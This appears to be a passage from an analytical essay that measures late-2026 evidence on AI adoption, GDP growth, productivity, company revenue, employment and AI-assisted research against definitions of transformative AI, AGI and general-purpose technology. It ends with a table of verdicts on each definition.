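This works with hindsight because companies can pay after the profits arrive. Nobody has to predict which model will produce the windfall, and companies may be willing to sign while such profits still seem unlikely. Tying the threshold to world output also avoids the problem that ruined the computer export limit, because the threshold rises as the economy grows.

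Profit is still an imperfect sign of social change, as it was in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. A company could also move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed. The clause is much better suited to sharing wealth than to preventing harm, because a payment can't reverse a catastrophe and there might be no court left to enforce it.

### The European category

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which is easy to confuse with a general-purpose technology. It means a single model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. Because the definition depends on what a model can do rather than its effects on society, a model with three customers can qualify, and a narrow system that transformed one industry would not.

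The Act's definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The superhuman machine in its sealed building would therefore not count as a general-purpose AI model, even though almost anyone would call it superintelligent.

The Act imposes further duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with especially powerful capabilities. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including how many businesses and people use it. Counting users is a step towards measuring a model's effects, but it shows only how widely the model is used.

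### Can computing power or capability stand in for effects?

A major advantage of a threshold for computing power, or compute, is that it can apply years before any effect on society, because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. Forecasters have used compute in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated it as a key bottleneck, so the date when enough of it becomes affordable could serve as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI.

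Training compute is only loosely connected to transformative effects. Cotra's own estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She acknowledged that the proxy could also fail in either direction. Several specialised models might transform the economy before a single general one became affordable, or developers might have enough compute but lack suitable data and training environments. Lawmakers would have to choose a single number despite this uncertainty, whereas forecasters can give a range of dates.

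That number also becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After three years it takes about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$, well under the European threshold. A fixed training threshold would miss more and more dangerous systems, unlike the computer export limit, which covered more and more harmless machines as technology improved. Maas therefore calls compute a useful reference but possibly an unstable proxy.

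Testing what a model can do avoids this problem, but regulators must choose what to compare the model with. Some proposals cover models that exceed the best existing ones. That standard rises as the field advances, so the rules could stop covering last year's model just as criminals learned to exploit it. Maas finds fixed lists of dangerous capabilities more promising, though regulators might leave out a capability nobody foresaw, and a test might miss one that appears only when users combine the model with other tools.

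A capability threshold is a good substitute for effects when a single use could do enormous damage. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a regulator doesn't need to wait for economic statistics. The threshold works poorly when the harm depends on millions of ordinary decisions. Cheap systems of moderate ability could put many people out of work without any of them reaching a dangerous-capability threshold, while a much more capable system that nobody could afford would not. Governments already deal with unemployment after it appears, through benefits and retraining that expand when more people need them, so a trigger based on realised effects would come late but could still help.

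## How AI in late 2026 measures against each definition

By the end of 2026, official statistics and company accounts covered enough of AI's use, cost and revenue to test most of the definitions. They describe the United States in much more detail than the rest of the world, and hardly any of them separate AI's effects from those of other causes.

### Adoption and complementary innovation

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, which makes its survey the best record of how widely American firms use AI. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and started asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only for its accounts could answer no to the old question and yes to the new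 one. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 percent to the new one in February 2026. Much of that increase probably comes from the new wording, so answers from before and after the change aren't comparable.

On the new Census question, the share of all American firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison's averages for October are 40.7 percent for the largest firms and between 21 and 24 percent for each size group with fewer than 50 employees.

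The wording changed again on 19 October, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the next survey the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, while the share answering yes slipped to 24.2 percent. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. Without those answers, the share answering yes rose slightly, from 27.2 to 28.1 percent, so the dip is poor evidence that firms were giving up AI.

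Other surveys give very different figures. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Eric Brown, 2026) compares three American estimates from the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, and about 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work. A third survey, which weights each firm by its number of employees, gave 78 percent. All three could be right because they measure different things. In an economy with nine firms of 10 employees and one firm of 910, suppose only the large firm uses AI, and only 300 of its employees use it themselves. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, 30 percent of workers use it, and 91 percent of workers have an employer that uses it. The share of workers who use AI seems closest to what economists mean by "pervasive", and 41 percent is already wide use.

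This use is often light, though. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 American small-business owners, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). All of these owners had been through a Goldman training programme, so they may well be keener on AI than most owners.

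OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its most capable reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds grew only 1.4-fold. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's point that few people use reasoning models, at least for businesses that already pay for OpenAI's products. OpenAI also checked whether departments used these models more when test scores for their kind of work improved. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, which could have arisen by chance.

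Complementary innovation is the weakest part of the case for AI as a general-purpose technology. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, judge that AI appears to have all three features of such a technology. As evidence of continued improvement, they cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. Their examples of complementary innovation are coding assistants, search tools and chips, most of which come from the AI and software industries. These are more like the better generators and wiring in the history of electricity than the redesigned factories that raised productivity.

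AI partly meets Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition. It is in wide use and improving fast, but other industries have only begun to build their own inventions on it. Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition requires a protracted effect on the whole economy, which AI has not yet had.

### World growth and the American boom

The growth thresholds are easier to check. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, down from 3.5 percent in 2025, and by 3.4 percent in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). Cotra's definition requires 20 to 30 percent. The comparison presumably understates AI's effect a little, because the IMF credits AI investment with offsetting part of the damage from war in the Middle East.

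Even the IMF's optimistic scenario for AI has a modest economic effect. 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) reports that if AI investment pays off well and early, world output in 2029 would be 0.6 percent above the main forecast, or about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year over three years. The IMF's warning scenario has a larger effect, with a 20 percent fall in American share prices and world growth 1.1 percent below the main estimates by 2028, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026).

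American growth looks more dramatic, at an annualised rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Courtenay Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That means the economy grew by about 1.06 percent in three months and would grow by 4.3 percent if it kept up that pace for a year, which it seldom does. The rate was 2.2 percent in the previous quarter and 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and the IMF expects 2.3 percent for 2026 as a whole.

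Investment in AI clearly contributed. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), which covers the first official estimate for the quarter, gives annualised growth of 37.4 percent in spending on information-processing equipment. But economists disagree about how much of this spending ends up in GDP, and some of their estimates don't even have the same sign:

| Estimate | Period | Effect on US growth, percentage points |
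|---|---|---|
| Torsten Slok of Apollo, on AI investment | Recent growth | +1.3 |
| Capital Economics, on AI investment | 2025, and about the same in 2026 | +0.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, on AI investment | 2027 | +0.6, or +0.2 without semiconductors |
| Euler, on imports of AI equipment | Third quarter of 2026 | −1.5 |

The figures come from EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026), CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) and *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Those from the Russian analysts at Euler come from Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026).

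Imports explain much of the spread. GDP adds up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on foreign servers, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so GDP rises by only $30 million. Investment figures alone therefore overstate AI's contribution to growth. Коммерсантъ concludes that AI is holding American growth back, but it overlooks that the imported servers also count as investment. Some of the imports also came early because a tariff on related goods was due in December. Goldman's smaller figure, which leaves out semiconductors, and Capital Economics' 0.3 points seem nearer the true effect on output so far. Even Slok's 1.3 points would be small compared with the 17 points needed to raise growth from 3 percent to 20.

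### Productivity and revenue

The threshold that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal propose concerns total factor productivity, which has to grow at three to five times its historical rate. Quarterly releases give output per hour, so we have to convert. By the earlier growth formula, with capital receiving a third of income and normal productivity growth of 1 percent, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{3\%}{2/3} = 4.5\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{5\%}{2/3} = 7.5\%$$

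a year in output per hour. The actual figure for the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The annualised rate for that quarter alone was 3.6 percent, still short of the mark.

US output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year in the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The current cycle began three years before ChatGPT appeared, and Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects earlier causes. Measured growth might understate AI's contribution because of the J-curve, but adding the 0.8 points from the worked example of the J-curve would bring the latest yearly figure to 2.9 percent, which doesn't change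 the verdict.

Company revenue shows how much customers will pay for AI, and it is growing at an extraordinary rate from a tiny base. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and world output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The ratio is

$$\frac{33}{118{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$$

That understates the current pace. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue for the first half of the year, which implies that the third quarter alone brought in about $16.7 billion, more than the first two quarters combined. Four such quarters would total $67 billion, or just under 0.06 percent of world output. Revenue for the nine months was 13 times the figure a year earlier. At that growth rate, Anthropic would pass 1 percent of world output in little more than a year, but customers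 would have to spend over a trillion dollars a year on its products.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's share of the economy. Anthropic's revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers of computing power, so adding the sales of chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers would count some of the same dollars several times. Revenue also excludes the value customers get beyond what they pay. Profit would be a worse measure. Nolan reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but Anthropic's 2026 accounts include a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion for the rising value of its convertible notes, so the loss is a poor guide to how the business is doing.

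### Jobs, code and finished products

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Tests of paid work suggest that current systems don't meet this definition. The best system completes about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and none of the tests covers nursing or construction. If machines were better than people at most work and reasonably cheap, hiring should show some sign of it, although employment figures can't establish what the systems are capable of.

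The August 2026 update of the Stanford "Canaries" study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but reported no widespread displacement.

Most other evidence shows little effect. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the past three years. Carollo and colleagues call the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed, though they accept that AI has had some effect on people early in their careers. In the Goldman survey, 84 percent of the owners who used AI said it had not changed their workforce, while 6 percent had cut staff because of it and 5 percent had added some.

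These findings can all be true. If young people in exposed jobs made up 3 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.6 percent, which an executive with a few hundred staff might not notice. Firms may also be adjusting in ways that a question about staff numbers misses. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 26 percent of small businesses had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off in response to AI. Skipping a hire, which mostly hurts people who don't yet have a job, was about four times as common as laying someone off.

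The cause of the Canaries gap is unsettled. If exposed occupations are concentrated in industries that borrow heavily to expand, higher interest rates could reduce junior hiring there even if AI had no effect. The fall in labour's share of output is also ambiguous evidence. The Tribune reports that the share fell to 53 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Replacing workers with machines would lower it, but so would anything else that made profits grow faster than pay.

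AI has gone furthest in software, but even there the number of products has grown much less than the amount of work done. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it, and persuade people to use it. In the terms of the two-task economy, AI has made task A much easier, and task B now limits total output. AI that writes most of a company's code has therefore not taken over most of the valuable work of making software.

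The executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they told Yotzov and colleagues that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Neither forecast resembles AGI replacing the workforce or comes close to meeting Beckstead's definition, which requires a transformation as large as the one cheap machines for every job would bring.

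### Research by AI

If AI did most research, several of the verdicts could change quickly. The laboratories have started to publish their own measures of how much it does. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mint reports from the prospectus that Claude wrote 90 percent of contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. All these figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product, and the prospectus is meant to sell shares.

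OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed somebody to step in.

Even if Claude did 26 percent of research work instantly and at no cost, the rest would take as long as before. By the formula for partly automated economies, research could then go at most $1/(1-0.26)$, or about 1.35, times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to jump more than 20-fold at the start. The limit rises steeply as the automated share grows, but an AI that writes 90 percent of code does far less than 90 percent of research.

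The evidence for a feedback loop would be stronger if improvement sped up while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed roughly constant. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Carollo and colleagues cite is fast, but a single growth rate can't show whether improvement is speeding up or whether AI is the reason.

There are few independent checks. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they suggest that judging which results are sound and worth having was harder for the agents than running the experiments. Counting lines of code doesn't measure that judgment.

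Mathematics provides evidence on the other side. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. If the result holds, AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work. But mathematics needs no laboratory, so both optimists and people who foresee bottlenecks would expect AI to succeed there first.

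Current systems don't meet the ability condition in Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's definition of machine superintelligence, because they still fail at many ordinary freelance projects. Under an order from Trump, the federal government now calls every AI system "Super Intelligence", but the order changed only the name.

### Irreversible change and military power

Lost skills and closed training courses would be evidence that the change AI has brought is hard to undo, but few businesses have fully integrated AI, so most could probably still go back to working without it. Employers' failure to hire beginners is more worrying, because a profession that takes on none for ten years will eventually lack experienced people too. "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" reports that employment has fallen among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, relative to other workers. That fall could be an early stage of this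 problem, but nobody can yet tell whether it will last.

Some companies are becoming more firmly committed to AI through their spending. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. That makes retreat very expensive for Anthropic and its suppliers, but it doesn't mean society can't turn back. According to CBS News, economists expect the Democrats' wins in the November midterm elections to slow data centre construction and raise its cost, so voters still have some influence. Capital Economics estimates that a 10 percent yearly fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1 percent off growth, though it thinks falling share prices and consumer spending could do more damage.

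A military transformation would show up in the equipment, training and command structures of armed forces, which productivity figures and surveys of firms don't measure.

Leung's definition of a strategic general-purpose technology is easier to meet because it requires only potential. Anthropic's revenue shows that developers can capture economic value from AI. One example of states' political interest is Trump's statement to the United Nations in September, quoted by IBTimes UK, that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins".

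### Verdicts

Verdicts marked "potential" involve forecasting what existing systems could do or judging their abilities. They are less certain than those marked "realised" because existing systems could still do more as people learn to use them.

| Definition | Potential or realised | Verdict in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | Realised | Partly met | Wide use and fast improvement; few complementary inventions outside software |
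| Strategic general-purpose technology | Potential | Met | Many uses, value that firms can capture, and plausible effects on security |
| General-purpose military transformation | Realised | Cannot yet be told | Economic data don't show how far armed forces have changed |
| Karnofsky's Definition 1 | Realised | Not met | No transition is visible; whether one is already "locked in" cannot be told |
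| Karnofsky's Definition 2 | Mostly potential | Not met | AI can't do most jobs of 2016, or all the work of scientists, unaided |
| Dafoe's transformative AI | Potential | Cannot yet be told | "Radical" has no threshold, and AI might shift power before it changes output |
| Cotra's transformative AI | Potential | Not met | Too much work still needs people for a tenfold speed-up |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' transformative AI | Realised | Not met | Output per hour grew 2.1 percent in a year; the threshold is about 4.5 |
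| Narrowly transformative AI | Potential | Met | AI surveillance alone could lastingly change one domain, politics |
| Transformative AI, middle level | Potential | Cannot yet be told | Use is broad but shallow, and most of it still looks reversible |
| Radically transformative AI | Potential | Not met | Existing systems seem unable to cause a sudden break in health or income |
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | Potential (ability only) | Not met | AI fails most projects in one broad test of remote work, and physical work remains |
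| Beckstead's AGI | Realised | Not met | No transformation on the scale of replacing all labour |
| Machine superintelligence | Potential | Not met | AI doesn't greatly exceed people across the board, and its research still needs them |
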